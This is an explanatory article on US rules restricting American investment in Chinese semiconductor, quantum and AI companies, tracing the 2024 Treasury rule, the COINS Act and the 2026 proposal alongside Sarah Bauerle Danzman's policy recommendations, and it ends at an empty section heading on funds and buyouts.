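# Sarah Bauerle Danzman on US outbound investment rules for AI, semiconductors and quantum technology

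## How the United States restricts investment in Chinese technology

Outbound investment is investment by US persons in businesses abroad. Since 2 January 2025 the US government has banned some outbound investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence (AI), and required investors to report others. President Biden started the programme on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105 (the outbound order), which directed the Treasury to write detailed rules. The Treasury issued them on 28 October 2024 (the 2024 rule). In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute and widened it through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act). The Treasury published a draft regulation to carry out the act on 22 October 2026 (the 2026 proposal). The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulation of U.S. Outbound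 Investment to China* (2026), describes the act as the first to set up a specific programme restricting outbound investment, but says the programme remains narrowly targeted.

Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University who studies how governments regulate foreign investment, joined this debate before the outbound order existed. Bauerle Danzman worked at the State Department in 2019–2020 on matters before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that reviews foreign investment coming into the country, and is now a non-resident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Bauerle Danzman testified on outbound investment to the Senate Banking Committee in September 2022 and on investment security to a House Financial Services subcommittee in July 2025. Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for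 a New American Security, another think tank, wrote the 2022 design proposal *Sand in the Silicon* and the *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Illusion of Controls". They also signed comment letters to the Treasury in 2023 and 2024 with several other researchers.

### What export controls and CFIUS leave out

Before 2025 the US government had two main tools for keeping sensitive technology from rival militaries. Under export controls, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain goods, software and technical know-how abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines a small share of foreign purchases of US businesses, case by case, and can recommend imposing conditions on a purchase or blocking it.

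Neither export controls nor CFIUS reviews cover an American venture capitalist who buys a tenth of a Beijing start-up, joins its board and introduces its founders to engineers and later investors. Export controls do not apply if no controlled item or know-how crosses the border, and CFIUS has no role because nobody is buying a US business. The Treasury described this gap in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), the notice it issued alongside the outbound investment order. It argued that US investments often bring intangible benefits, such as standing, help with management, access to markets and to talent and investor networks, and easier fundraising later on. It also argued that the Chinese government can direct companies to obtain technologies for national security ends and compel them to share what they develop with the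 military and the security services. An American investor who helps a commercial chip firm grow may therefore unintentionally help the People's Liberation Army.

The 2018 bill that strengthened CFIUS at first contained provisions on outbound investment. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers and officials diluted or dropped them because of business pressure and other policy considerations, and Congress reformed export controls instead.

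The emphasis on intangible benefits explains much of the 2024 rule's design. In the preamble to *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the US Treasury restates its focus on investments likely to convey both capital and intangible benefits. The Treasury exempted most stock market purchases, which a regulator worried about money alone would have restricted first because Americans can use them to put large sums into Chinese companies.

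### The 2024 rule, step by step

The 2024 rule bans some deals, requires investors to report others, and leaves the rest unrestricted. Investors work through six questions to determine for themselves which category a deal falls into, and no official approves or refuses it. The Treasury had said in 2023 that it was not considering case-by-case review like that of CFIUS. It published a full draft in June 2024, received more than 40 comment letters, and kept the draft's main structure in the final rule.

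The outbound order applies to US persons, which include US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies formed under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American who manages a fund from Singapore is therefore covered. A US company's foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but the parent must report any deal by a foreign entity it controls that a US person would have had to report. It must also take all reasonable steps to prevent such an entity from making any deal that the rule would forbid to a US person. Americans in senior jobs at foreign funds may not knowingly direct a banned deal, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that executives and directors can avoid liability by properly recusing themselves.

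A target is a covered company if it has a Chinese connection and engages in a listed activity. It has a Chinese connection if its headquarters, principal place of business or registration is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese persons, companies or government bodies together own at least 50 percent of it. A Dutch-registered firm with a 60 percent Chinese owner therefore meets this test. The activity must fall within the rule's technical definitions for semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. A parent company is also covered if it has a stake or a board seat in a covered firm and more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs is attributable to such firms.

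The rule applies only to certain kinds of deal, most plainly the purchase of shares. The Congressional Research Service also lists certain debt financing, joint ventures, and greenfield investment, meaning the purchase, leasing or development of operations or property in China. Loans count mainly when the lender can convert them into shares or gains rights over the borrower's management. The rule also covers an American who joins a foreign fund as a limited partner, supplying capital but leaving decisions to the fund's manager, if the American knows that the fund is likely to invest in Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors or quantum technology.

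The main exceptions to the rule are for passive investment, which supplies money but no control, special rights or expertise. They cover publicly traded securities, as well as a limited partner's commitment to a fund if it is no more than $2 million or if the fund promises by contract not to use the partner's capital for covered deals. These exceptions do not apply if the investor obtains rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Other exceptions cover certain transfers between a US parent and its own foreign subsidiary, shares that employees receive as pay, buyouts that end Chinese ownership, and some transactions in third countries. The Treasury Secretary can also exempt a particular deal in the national interest. The scope of these exceptions was one of the main disputes over the rule's design.

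Investors have duties under the rules only if they know the relevant facts, but the Treasury counts awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as knowledge. It also treats investors as knowing what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. In judging the inquiry, it considers what information and contractual assurances the investor could have obtained. An investor who learns only after closing that a deal was covered must file a notice within 30 days of finding out. The Treasury may still find that the investor had the relevant knowledge at the time of the deal, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

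**Is the deal banned, reportable or free?** This depends on what the target does.

- In semiconductors, the ban covers chip-design software, certain manufacturing and packaging tools, supercomputers, and the design, fabrication or packaging of certain advanced chips. Design, fabrication or packaging of any other chip is reportable.
- In quantum technology, nearly everything on the list is banned: quantum computers and their critical components, certain sensors, and quantum networks and communication systems.
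- In AI, the answer turns on a system's intended use and on how much computing power its developer used to train it.

A deal outside all of these categories is unrestricted, and the investor files nothing. For a reportable deal, the investor submits an electronic form within 30 days after completion, with details of the buyer, the target, the transaction and the technology. The Treasury may therefore learn of the deal only after the money has changed hands. The US Treasury's 2026 proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or about five a month, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

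The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, sets the penalties. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The US Treasury lists the fixed sum as $377,700 after an inflation adjustment on 17 January 2025. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also void a banned deal or force the investor to sell, and it considers voluntary disclosure when deciding how to respond.

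In the first penalty case, the Treasury fined Amidi, LLC, $200,000 for not filing a notice of a $92,478 investment that a Chinese fund it controlled made in Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics and AI company, in April 2025 (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). Amidi's group includes the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. According to *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, the Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October. The fixed sum mattered because twice the value of the deal would have been only $184,956. Small investors who fail to report a deal when required therefore risk a fine larger than their investment.

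### A US fund and a Chinese chip designer

Suppose a venture capital fund registered in Delaware wants to buy 12 percent of a private chip design company in Shanghai for $20 million. The fund is a US person because it is organized under Delaware law. The target is headquartered in China and designs integrated circuits, which is a listed activity whatever the chips are for. Buying shares is a covered transaction. The exception for publicly traded securities does not apply because the company is private, and the limited-partner exception does not apply because the fund is buying the stake directly.

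Whether the fund may invest in the Shanghai company depends on which chips the company designs. The Treasury took its threshold from export controls. When it issued the 2024 rule, the threshold was 4,800 points of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For chips that pack a great deal of performance into a small area of silicon, it was 1,600. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores 4,992. If the company designs a processor of that class, the fund may not invest, even if every other product is simple. If the company designs only chips that regulate power in household appliances, the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing.

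So the fund's lawyers have to ask for specifications, read whatever the company has published, and include a warranty in the purchase agreement that the company designs nothing above the threshold. If the company refuses to answer and the fund buys anyway, the fund cannot safely claim later that it didn't know.

If the company had listed its shares in Hong Kong, the fund could have bought them on the exchange without notifying anyone, provided it gained no special rights. A US pension scheme that put $1.5 million into a Hong Kong manager's fund as a limited partner would also be exempt, even if that fund then bought the same 12 percent. To be exempt when investing $5 million, the scheme would need the manager to promise by contract not to use its money in such deals.

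### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

The outbound order rests on a national emergency that the president has to renew every year, and a later president could revoke it. The COINS Act gives the programme a firmer legal basis. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, and it gave the Treasury 450 days to issue regulations, according to the law firm White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. The deadline is 13 March 2027. The act's provisions last seven years, or until December 2032 if counted from signature.

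Congress kept the division between banned and reportable deals but broadened the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to China as countries of concern. It also adds high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems (missiles and vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound) to the three original sectors, and leaves the technical definitions to the Treasury. A company may now be covered because Chinese persons direct or control it, even if they own less than half. The act also lets the Treasury publish a database of covered companies and exempt very small investments, and it creates a separate power to impose sanctions on certain firms with Chinese ties.

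The law firm Skadden reports in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) that existing exceptions, penalties and waivers largely remain, and that there is a new procedure for advisory opinions on how to interpret the regulations. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, Skadden notes, but the Treasury's budget request at the time was for less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff.

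The 2026 proposal turns the act into draft regulations. The Treasury used its power under the act to add biotechnology, a sector that Congress had not named, and proposed a ban without first trying a notification requirement. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) lists the covered activities, which include using biological systems to make pharmaceutical compounds or biofuels, producing brain-computer interfaces, and building biomanufacturing equipment. The wording covers vaccines and antibody drugs, so the sector includes much ordinary medicine. The draft would also replace the current tests for AI with a ban on investing in any covered company that develops an AI system.

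Lawyers and analysts disagree about how large a change the draft rule would make. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), calls the changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest", although it counts the AI and biotechnology restrictions among the most significant. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), considers the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad. Wiley is right that the framework stays the same, but Rhodium's reading fits the content better because the draft would ban many investments that now require only a form or nothing at all. Rhodium also points out a new duty for Americans who run foreign companies. They already may not direct banned deals, and the draft would also require them to personally notify the Treasury of any reportable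 deal they knowingly direct.

The draft adopts the act's test of direction or control and widens "principal place of business" to include where a company does its main work. Rhodium traces this change to Manus, an AI start-up that moved its legal home from China to Singapore, after which the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the US firm Benchmark Capital. Wiley's list of countries covered by the proposal includes China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not Venezuela.

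The rules would loosen slightly for small investments. According to the Associated Press report *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (ABC News, 2026), the regulation would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The Noematrix deal would still have been covered, because Amidi's subsidiary invested nearly twice that amount. As worded, the draft would have prohibited the deal, not just required it to be reported, because Noematrix develops AI.

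The Treasury is taking written comments until 7 December 2026 and will then issue a final rule. That rule will set its own effective date, and the statute requires it to allow a reasonable time for compliance (quoted in Covington, 2025). The proposal is not retroactive. It would put the new regulations in a separate part of the federal code and add dates to the old ones, so the Treasury would still judge earlier deals by the law in force when investors made them. The 2024 rule, which covers three sectors and one country of concern, applies until a final rule replaces it.

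## Fixed rules, case-by-case review or a list of companies

The 2024 rule leaves investors to judge their own deals. Officials could instead have examined each deal, as CFIUS does, or named the Chinese companies that Americans may not fund. Since 2022 Bauerle Danzman has recommended some use of all three methods, but she has changed the mix, most clearly on case-by-case review.

### The two-phase plan of 2022

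In *Sand in the Silicon*, which the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security published in September 2022, Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease proposed phasing in restrictions. Congress had just dropped outbound investment provisions from the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises US chip manufacturing.

Their plan was based on five principles. Restrictions should target the deals that pose the highest national security risk. Companies should be able to understand the restrictions, because companies would have to apply them first. The restrictions should not duplicate export controls, CFIUS reviews or sanctions, and they should not exceed what the government can administer. They should also help US diplomats persuade allies to adopt similar rules.

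The purpose was to slow China's development of its own sensitive technology. This meant technology that would fall under US export controls if it came from the United States, and emerging technology with likely security uses. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease wrote that controls could at best slow this development. They gave an example of what export controls miss: the experienced management that a chip factory needs besides machines and designs.

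Richard Ashooh, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, doubted that the gap was so wide. He and Bauerle Danzman both testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 29 September 2022. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 117-752*, Ashooh said that export rules already treat know-how as technology and that the only specific gap was cash. Export rules do cover a manual or a technical briefing about a controlled product. They seem less likely to cover an investor who coaches a founder or introduces the company to customers, the kind of help Bauerle Danzman described.

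Phase one of the plan would last 12 to 18 months and avoid case-by-case judgements while the government hired staff and gathered data. US investors would have to report every purchase of equity in a Chinese company that made anything matching an item on a US export-control list. They would also have to report stakes in companies working on selected emerging technologies, and in companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign firms. The requirement would cover passive investments, at least at first, because officials lacked reliable information about who was investing in what. The government would gain no new power to stop the deals reported.

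Phase one also included a ban that mirrored the US arms embargo on China. An American who could not export a military item to China could still invest in a Chinese company that made the same item, as long as the investor transferred no controlled know-how. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease wanted to prohibit such investments, including purely passive stakes, with few if any exceptions.

Phase one also included a list of companies. The NS-CMIC list names Chinese military-industrial and surveillance companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not buy. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease wanted the Treasury to be able to add companies in other critical technology sectors and to ban every kind of equity investment in them, including venture capital and joint ventures. The government would put companies on both this list and the Entity List where the evidence allowed. They pointed out that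 the Entity List had cut Huawei off from US technology but did not apply to US capital.

American diplomats would meanwhile try to win over allies. South Korea and Taiwan already had limited outbound controls and Japan was willing to talk, but Europe would be harder to persuade.

In phase two, officials would review US investments in Chinese semiconductor companies one by one. The reviews would cover "smart money", meaning investments that came with control, a board seat, a part in major decisions or access to non-public technical information. They would apply to design software and manufacturing equipment as well as to the design and fabrication of chips. Officials would weigh:

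- how much the deal would help China develop its own technology;
- how much that technology mattered to US security;
- whether foreign investors could replace the Americans;
- whether US investors could avoid the controls by moving key operations offshore;
- whether allies would impose similar controls.

They could then clear the deal, clear it with conditions or block it. They would start from a presumption of denial for technology that the Commerce Department controls on national security grounds. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease thought later phases might add other sectors, but expected AI to be difficult because it does not fit existing industry codes as neatly as chips do.

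### From review to fixed rules

*Toward a Balanced Outbound Investment Screening Regime* (2022), Bauerle Danzman's written testimony for the Senate hearing, appeared in the same month as the plan. In it, Bauerle Danzman warned Congress not to assume that a mirror image of CFIUS would work for outbound investment, and argued that Congress should adopt review only if it was reasonably sure that the government could monitor and enforce it.

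By May 2024 the advice was firmer. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, asked the commission, which advises Congress, to support a notification and prohibition regime instead of case-by-case review. Kilcrease (2024), in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, separate testimony dated the same day, called deal-by-deal screening "cumbersome and unnecessary". Neither repeated their joint call for reviews of chip investments. The Treasury had set such reviews aside in 2023, so both were defending an existing government decision, and the timing is no evidence that their advice led to it.

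Bauerle Danzman gave two main reasons for preferring fixed rules. The first was that US officials know less about Chinese companies than about American ones. When CFIUS reviews a purchase, it can compel the US business to hand over sensitive technical information. A Chinese start-up has no such obligation, and its government may forbid it to share such information.

Fixed rules shift this difficulty to the investor, who has to find out what the company makes before buying, though officials face it again when they investigate a possible violation. The investor is better placed to ask, since a founder who wants the money has a reason to answer. But officials running a review could use the same incentive by refusing any deal for which the investor could not supply the facts. The real advantage of fixed rules is that they require fewer facts. A lawyer applying a chip threshold needs the chip's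 specifications, whereas a reviewer would also have to judge what the deal would do for China's technology.

The other reason was that US regulators have less leverage over a Chinese company that takes American money than over a foreign company that buys a US business. The foreign buyer operates under US law and needs continuing approval from US regulators, while the Chinese company does not. This is mainly an argument against approving deals with conditions. If a foreign buyer promises CFIUS that it will keep certain data in the United States, officials can check, but they would struggle to check a similar promise by a chip designer in Shanghai.

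The leverage argument is much weaker against a review that ends in a plain yes or no, because the government would enforce the answer against the American investor, just as it enforces the 2024 rule. Bauerle Danzman also noted in 2022 that a multinational could route a blocked investment through a third country, but it could do that under either system.

Under fixed rules, investors know in advance what they may do and can plan around the limits. Fixed rules also need fewer officials. In 2022 Bauerle Danzman reminded the Senate that CFIUS occupied hundreds of staff across nine member agencies, and that Congress had set aside $20 million a year for five years when it expanded the committee's powers. The cost argument looks weaker now that the Treasury has received only about five outbound notifications a month, which a modest office could review. But that figure leaves out deals that investors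 dropped because of the ban, and a broader review would have drawn more filings.

Fixed rules leave little room for judgement. A company whose best chip falls just below the threshold can take American money if the investor files a form, while one just above it cannot take any, even if the two deals carry much the same risk. Case-by-case decisions are now made mainly through the Treasury Secretary's power to exempt a deal in the national interest. In written testimony from July 2025 (*Dr. Sarah Bauerle Danzman testifies before the House Committee on Financial Services*), Bauerle Danzman asked for a published procedure for such exemptions and quick notice of each decision to Congress and the public, warning that without oversight the programme could become a site of "special dealing".

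### Narrow sectors or the SDN list

Some members of Congress preferred to use the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The United States freezes the assets of companies on this list and largely cuts them off from the dollar system. Supporters pointed out that a ban on investing in a sector binds only Americans, so investors from other countries can keep investing. An SDN listing would deter many of those investors too, because they also need access to dollars.

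Bauerle Danzman replied in 2024 that heavy use of the list would push governments and companies to do more business outside the dollar. That would weaken future sanctions, and US officials would see less of the world's financial flows, making sanctions evasion and money laundering harder to catch. To list a company, officials must also gather substantial evidence that it is a national security threat, and the company can sue to get off the list. They could rarely gather such evidence about young firms with unproven technology, yet export controls work least well on these firms, and American investors' advice may matter most to them.

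The argument about the dollar depends on how many companies are listed. A few more listings would probably change little, but a list meant to replace sector bans would have to name a great many companies. The argument about young firms is stronger because it would hold even for a short list. A sector ban applies to a start-up from the day it begins covered work, while a company list applies only after officials have found the firm and made a case against it. Kilcrease adds that listed companies can evade restrictions through shell companies and subsidiaries, and that allies would be unlikely to copy an SDN-based approach. Kilcrease would also save the SDN list for a serious crisis with China, since using it now would encourage Beijing to build alternatives to the dollar system.

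Lists are easier for investors to use, because they can look up a name more quickly than they can audit a chip design. At a July 2025 hearing, Representative Roger Williams complained that the 2024 rule makes firms judge deals themselves without a published list of restricted companies (House Committee on Financial Services, *U.S. Policy on Investment Security*, hearing transcript, 2025).

### Closing the exit for venture capital

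Bauerle Danzman wanted narrow sector rules to do most of the work but kept a supporting role for the NS-CMIC list. The 2024 statement asked Congress to write the list into law and extend it to privately held companies. It also recommended opening the list to companies in a narrow, stable set of sectors, which could go beyond chips, quantum technology and AI. The main purpose was to discourage venture capital funds from backing start-ups whose technology might become dangerous later. The argument runs as follows:

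1. A fund buys a stake in a start-up before its technology has a clear use.
2. The fund is then stuck with the stake until another company buys the start-up or it sells shares to the public. Bauerle Danzman puts the wait at usually 15 years or more.
3. The fund's profit depends on what buyers will pay at that point, and many potential buyers are American.
4. The government announces early on which technologies will put a company on the NS-CMIC list.
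5. If the start-up succeeds in one of those technologies, the Treasury lists it, and US investors may no longer buy its shares, even passively.
6. Because the fund expects fewer buyers and a lower price, it never invests in the first place.

The fund, rather than officials, would have to guess which start-ups will matter. The 2024 rule's exception for publicly traded shares allows this exit.

The argument is weak on the fall in price, which may be small. In the same statement, Bauerle Danzman argues that barring passive American investment would do little to hold China back, because money is interchangeable and stock markets outside the United States are worth about $62.8 trillion. If that is right, other buyers may pay almost as much as Americans would have. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for a stake that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $400 million after 15 years and is otherwise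 worth nothing. Its expected return is about 15 percent a year. If losing American buyers cut the sale price by 30 percent, the expected return would still be about 12 percent a year, which would deter some funds but not all.

Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease's 2022 version was harsher because it would have covered selling and holding stakes in a listed company as well as buying them. A US fund might then be unable to sell its stake even if many foreign buyers wanted it. They wanted this risk to deter funds from investing at all, because forcing them to sell later would probably cause heavy American losses.

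Either version works only if funds believe, many years ahead, that the government will carry out the threat, which is a good reason to put the list in statute. Funds also need to know which technologies will lead to a listing. The White House's 2022 list of critical and emerging technologies included machine learning and deep learning under AI, categories that Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease considered far too broad to guide anyone.

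### Supply chains and the rival bills

The best-known early bill, Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn's National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, had a different purpose. It would have restricted investments partly because of their effect on US supply chains. Casey began his case for it in *Testimony of Senator Robert P. Casey, Jr. of Pennsylvania* (2022) with the decades-long loss of American manufacturing. According to the American Action Forum's *Outbound Investment Screening Proposals Should Be Narrow and Targeted*, the House included a companion bill in its COMPETES Act, but the Senate's competing package left it out. Negotiators then dropped it from the final CHIPS and Science Act.

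A version of the bill would have created a new committee to oversee investments and other dealings abroad. Thomas Feddo, who had led CFIUS at the Treasury, told the Senate hearing that this version could have affected virtually every US company, fund and bank doing international business. Companies might have had to share confidential details and get permission for capital investments, sharing of intellectual property and even some sales.

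Bauerle Danzman argued in 2022 that blocking a factory in China would not make the same factory profitable in the United States. Much US production had already moved abroad, and a rule about new investments would not bring it back. Subsidies such as those in the CHIPS and Science Act addressed the cause by making it more profitable to build in the United States. Courts usually defer to the president on national security, so blocking deals for other reasons would also invite lawsuits. If Congress instead broadened the definition of national security to cover those reasons, the public might stop trusting the term, and allies might adopt similar rules that hurt American companies.

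Senator Robert Menendez argued the opposite at the hearing, recalling that doctors and nurses had to improvise protective gear during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bauerle Danzman answered that Congress should not draw too many lessons from a temporary shock, and that companies usually move production because manufacturing in the United States is unprofitable. Her answer is less convincing for a plant that is profitable in Ohio but would be more profitable in Shenzhen than for one that would lose money at home. A ban might keep the Ohio plant open, at some cost to the company.

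The 2022 plan did address one kind of supply-chain risk. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease thought American money and management could help Chinese makers of simpler technology crowd out safer suppliers in allied countries. They thought outbound controls could slow this even where the technology was already widely available.

By May 2024 the dispute had shifted from supply chains to how to restrict investment. According to Kilcrease, the Senate was moving towards mandatory notification, the House Financial Services Committee favoured traditional sanctions, and the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee proposed restrictions by sector.

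Representative Andy Barr's FIGHT China Act combined company lists with technology bans. At the July 2025 hearing, Barr cited a House select committee's finding that five venture capital firms had put more than $1.9 billion into AI companies that supported China's human rights abuses and military modernisation, and at least $1.2 billion into the Chinese chip industry. Barr argued that the government should use both sanctions and forward-looking bans on sensitive technologies, so that the rules were broad enough to stop harmful investment without impeding benign deals.

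Barr put this case to Brian Reissaus, a former senior CFIUS official, who answered that the right tool depended on the problem. He said a company list makes sense if any American investment in a company is harmful, because a list can also stop passive purchases. If the harm comes from the expertise that investors bring with their money, rules about active investment address most of it. Bauerle Danzman took the second view later in the hearing, saying that China already has plenty of capital to invest and mainly wants the know-how that comes with American investment.

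Barr also wanted investors to have a clear yes or no. Jonathan Samford, who heads a trade group for foreign companies in the United States, instead suggested CFIUS's case-by-case approach as a model.

Barr and Bauerle Danzman both combined sector rules with a company list, but they differed mostly on the kind of list. Barr spoke of "time-tested sanctions", while Bauerle Danzman warned in written testimony for the hearing that unilateral financial sanctions on outbound investment would divide the United States from its allies and probably backfire.

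### What Congress chose

The COINS Act, which became law five months after that hearing, kept fixed rules, as Bauerle Danzman had advised in 2024, and so departed from the second phase of the 2022 plan. Congress also defined the programme's reach by technology and left out the supply-chain test that Casey and Cornyn had wanted. But the act covered more technologies than the outbound order had, while Bauerle Danzman's 2025 testimony had asked for a very narrow set.

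Congress came closer to Barr's position on company lists by adding a separate sanctions power. The optional database of covered companies could address Williams's complaint. If presidents use the sanctions power rarely, and against military suppliers, it would carry little of the risk to the dollar that Bauerle Danzman described.

The 2026 proposal would also still let a venture capital fund that can legally back a Chinese start-up today sell its shares to American investors when the company goes public, unless the government has by then put the company on the NS-CMIC list or imposed other sanctions on it.

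## Which deals and which AI systems the rules should cover

No official reviews individual deals under the 2024 rule, so its definitions determine what Americans may fund. Bauerle Danzman commented on those definitions three times while the Treasury was writing them. Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues (2023), in *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, responded to the outline the Treasury published with the outbound order. Bauerle Danzman wrote the statement of May 2024 alone, drawing heavily on that letter for its design advice and crediting it. Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, responded to the full draft of June 2024. Emily Kilcrease, Tim Fist and Ngor Luong co-signed both letters, Emily Weinstein only the first and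 Geoffrey Gertz only the second.

The signatories thought both drafts closely matched the principles of the 2022 plan. Most of their requests concerned deals that might fall just outside the definitions, so that an investor could help a Chinese company without triggering the rule.

### When an investor brings more than money

The US Treasury justified the programme by the intangible benefits that American investors bring, but its 2023 outline included no direct test for those benefits. It proposed to cover mostly the same kinds of deal as the final rule does, and to exempt investments that looked passive. Investors would lose the exemption if they gained special rights, such as a board seat, board observer status, or a say in business decisions beyond voting their shares.

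The 2023 letter asked for clear indicators of when a deal conveys intangible benefits. In the 2024 statement, Bauerle Danzman set out a four-part test. The rule would cover a deal if any one of these conditions held:

- the US investor has a role in the company's "substantive decision making", a concept borrowed from the CFIUS regulations;
- the investor does one of a list of specified things for the company, such as providing management expertise;
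- the investment gives the investor control, defined as a fixed percentage;
- the investment gives the investor certain management or governance rights short of control.

Her reason was that formal rights are a poor guide to influence in China, where the rule of law and shareholder protection are weak and people often exercise control informally. A veto in a shareholder agreement may have little effect if no court will enforce it, and an investor with no special rights may still influence the founder. She also expected that investors who wanted to stay in China would move to arrangements that a rights-based rule did not cover, such as venture debt, business consulting and research collaborations between universities.

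Suppose an American fund lends $3 million to a chip start-up in Shanghai. The loan cannot convert into shares and comes with no board seat, but one of the fund's partners spends a day a week helping to run the company. The 2023 outline would not have covered this loan, but the four-part test would have, because the lender provides management expertise.

The statement says the outline covers only investments that pass a control threshold or confer special rights. That is true of the exemptions, but the main definition is broader. It would have covered an American's purchase of 1 percent of a private Chinese chip designer, even with no special rights. If the four conditions had been the only test, the rule would have excluded small private stakes like that one but extended to informal help, such as a lender helping to run the company.

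The Treasury did not adopt the test. Its June 2024 draft added loans that let the lender make management decisions or appoint directors, which closed part of the gap for venture debt, but coverage still depended on formal rights, as it did in the final rule. One commenter had objected that the Treasury was in effect regulating access to expertise and professional networks, and that the emergency powers statute behind the programme protects sharing that kind of information. The Treasury replied that it regulates transactions, and that giving a company access to expertise or networks is not a covered transaction. A test that applied only to people who also invest might have withstood this objection. Consulting without any investment would have remained outside the rule with or without such a test.

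### Expansion with a company's own money

The 2023 outline exempted any transfer of funds from a US parent to its subsidiary in China, because the Treasury wanted to avoid disrupting American companies' existing operations there. Bauerle Danzman accepted that aim but pointed out that the exemption would also let a company expand without limit if the parent supplied the money. A US chipmaker could have doubled the size of its Chinese plant, while another American company would have had to report or abandon a much smaller investment in a local competitor.

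Bauerle Danzman asked the Treasury to define which transfers were "routine" and which paid for material expansion. For chips, she suggested borrowing from the CHIPS and Science Act, which already limited how much companies that took its subsidies could expand in China.

In June 2024 the US Treasury narrowed the exemption to transactions that supported ongoing operations or activities outside the listed technologies. The exemption would not apply to new operations, joint ventures or the conversion of an existing business to a listed activity. The Treasury reasoned that buying or creating a subsidiary would usually have been a covered deal already, and that policing later transfers would burden American parent companies more than it would improve security. That reasoning is weak for subsidiaries that existed before the programme, because nobody had tested those investments against the rule.

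The 2024 rule exempts transfers that maintain listed activities the subsidiary was already engaged in before 2 January 2025. The word "maintain" suggests that doubling a plant would not qualify, so the Treasury moved towards Bauerle Danzman's position. But the Treasury set no percentage at which maintenance becomes expansion, so a company that adds a production line while replacing old machines still has to judge for itself whether it is expanding. The law firm Davis Polk considers that the final rule did little to resolve the uncertainties commenters had raised.

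### When a company changes its business

A pivot is a company's move into a restricted technology after an American has invested in it. In the 2024 statement, Bauerle Danzman gave the example of a Chinese company that develops facial recognition software for commercial customers and later sells it to the government for surveillance. An American with a minority stake could not stop the change. She asked the Treasury to say whether such an investor would have to report the investment or sell it.

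The example fits the 2024 rule better than the 2023 outline she was discussing. Under the outline, software designed exclusively for facial recognition would have been reportable regardless of who the customers were. The Treasury later dropped facial recognition as a separate category and looked instead at uses such as mass surveillance.

Under the 2024 rule, an American fund could buy 8 percent of a company in Hangzhou whose software lets shoppers pay by showing their face. If the company trained its system with modest computing power and had no plans for government work, the fund would file nothing. Two years later, the company could begin selling to the police for mass surveillance.

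The fund may keep its shares but may not buy more, because the company now intends its AI system for a banned use. If the fund holds a loan that converts into shares, the conversion counts as a new deal. The Treasury included this provision partly to catch companies that had changed their business since the loan was made. But the fund's partners may still advise the founders and introduce them to engineers, as long as they break no other law, such as export controls, even though the programme is meant to deny the company this kind of help.

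The investor's knowledge at the time of the purchase can change the result. If the founders had shown the fund a plan to win police contracts the following year, the Treasury could treat the fund as having known that the covered activity was likely.

Bauerle Danzman and colleagues asked in August 2024 that investors be required to report a company's move into sensitive work that they could not have foreseen, but did not ask for forced sales. Requiring only a report seems a sensible compromise, since a minority investor cannot prevent such a move and may find no buyer for its shares. The government would at least learn which American-backed companies had made one. The burden on investors would be small if they had to report only once they learned of the move, although some might then avoid asking about changes.

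The 2024 rule contains no such duty. It requires a late notice only for facts that were already true when the investor made the deal, not for a company's later change of business. The rule does cover a change that the American owner brings about, for instance by buying a factory to refit it for advanced chip packaging equipment.

### Funds, buyouts and large groups

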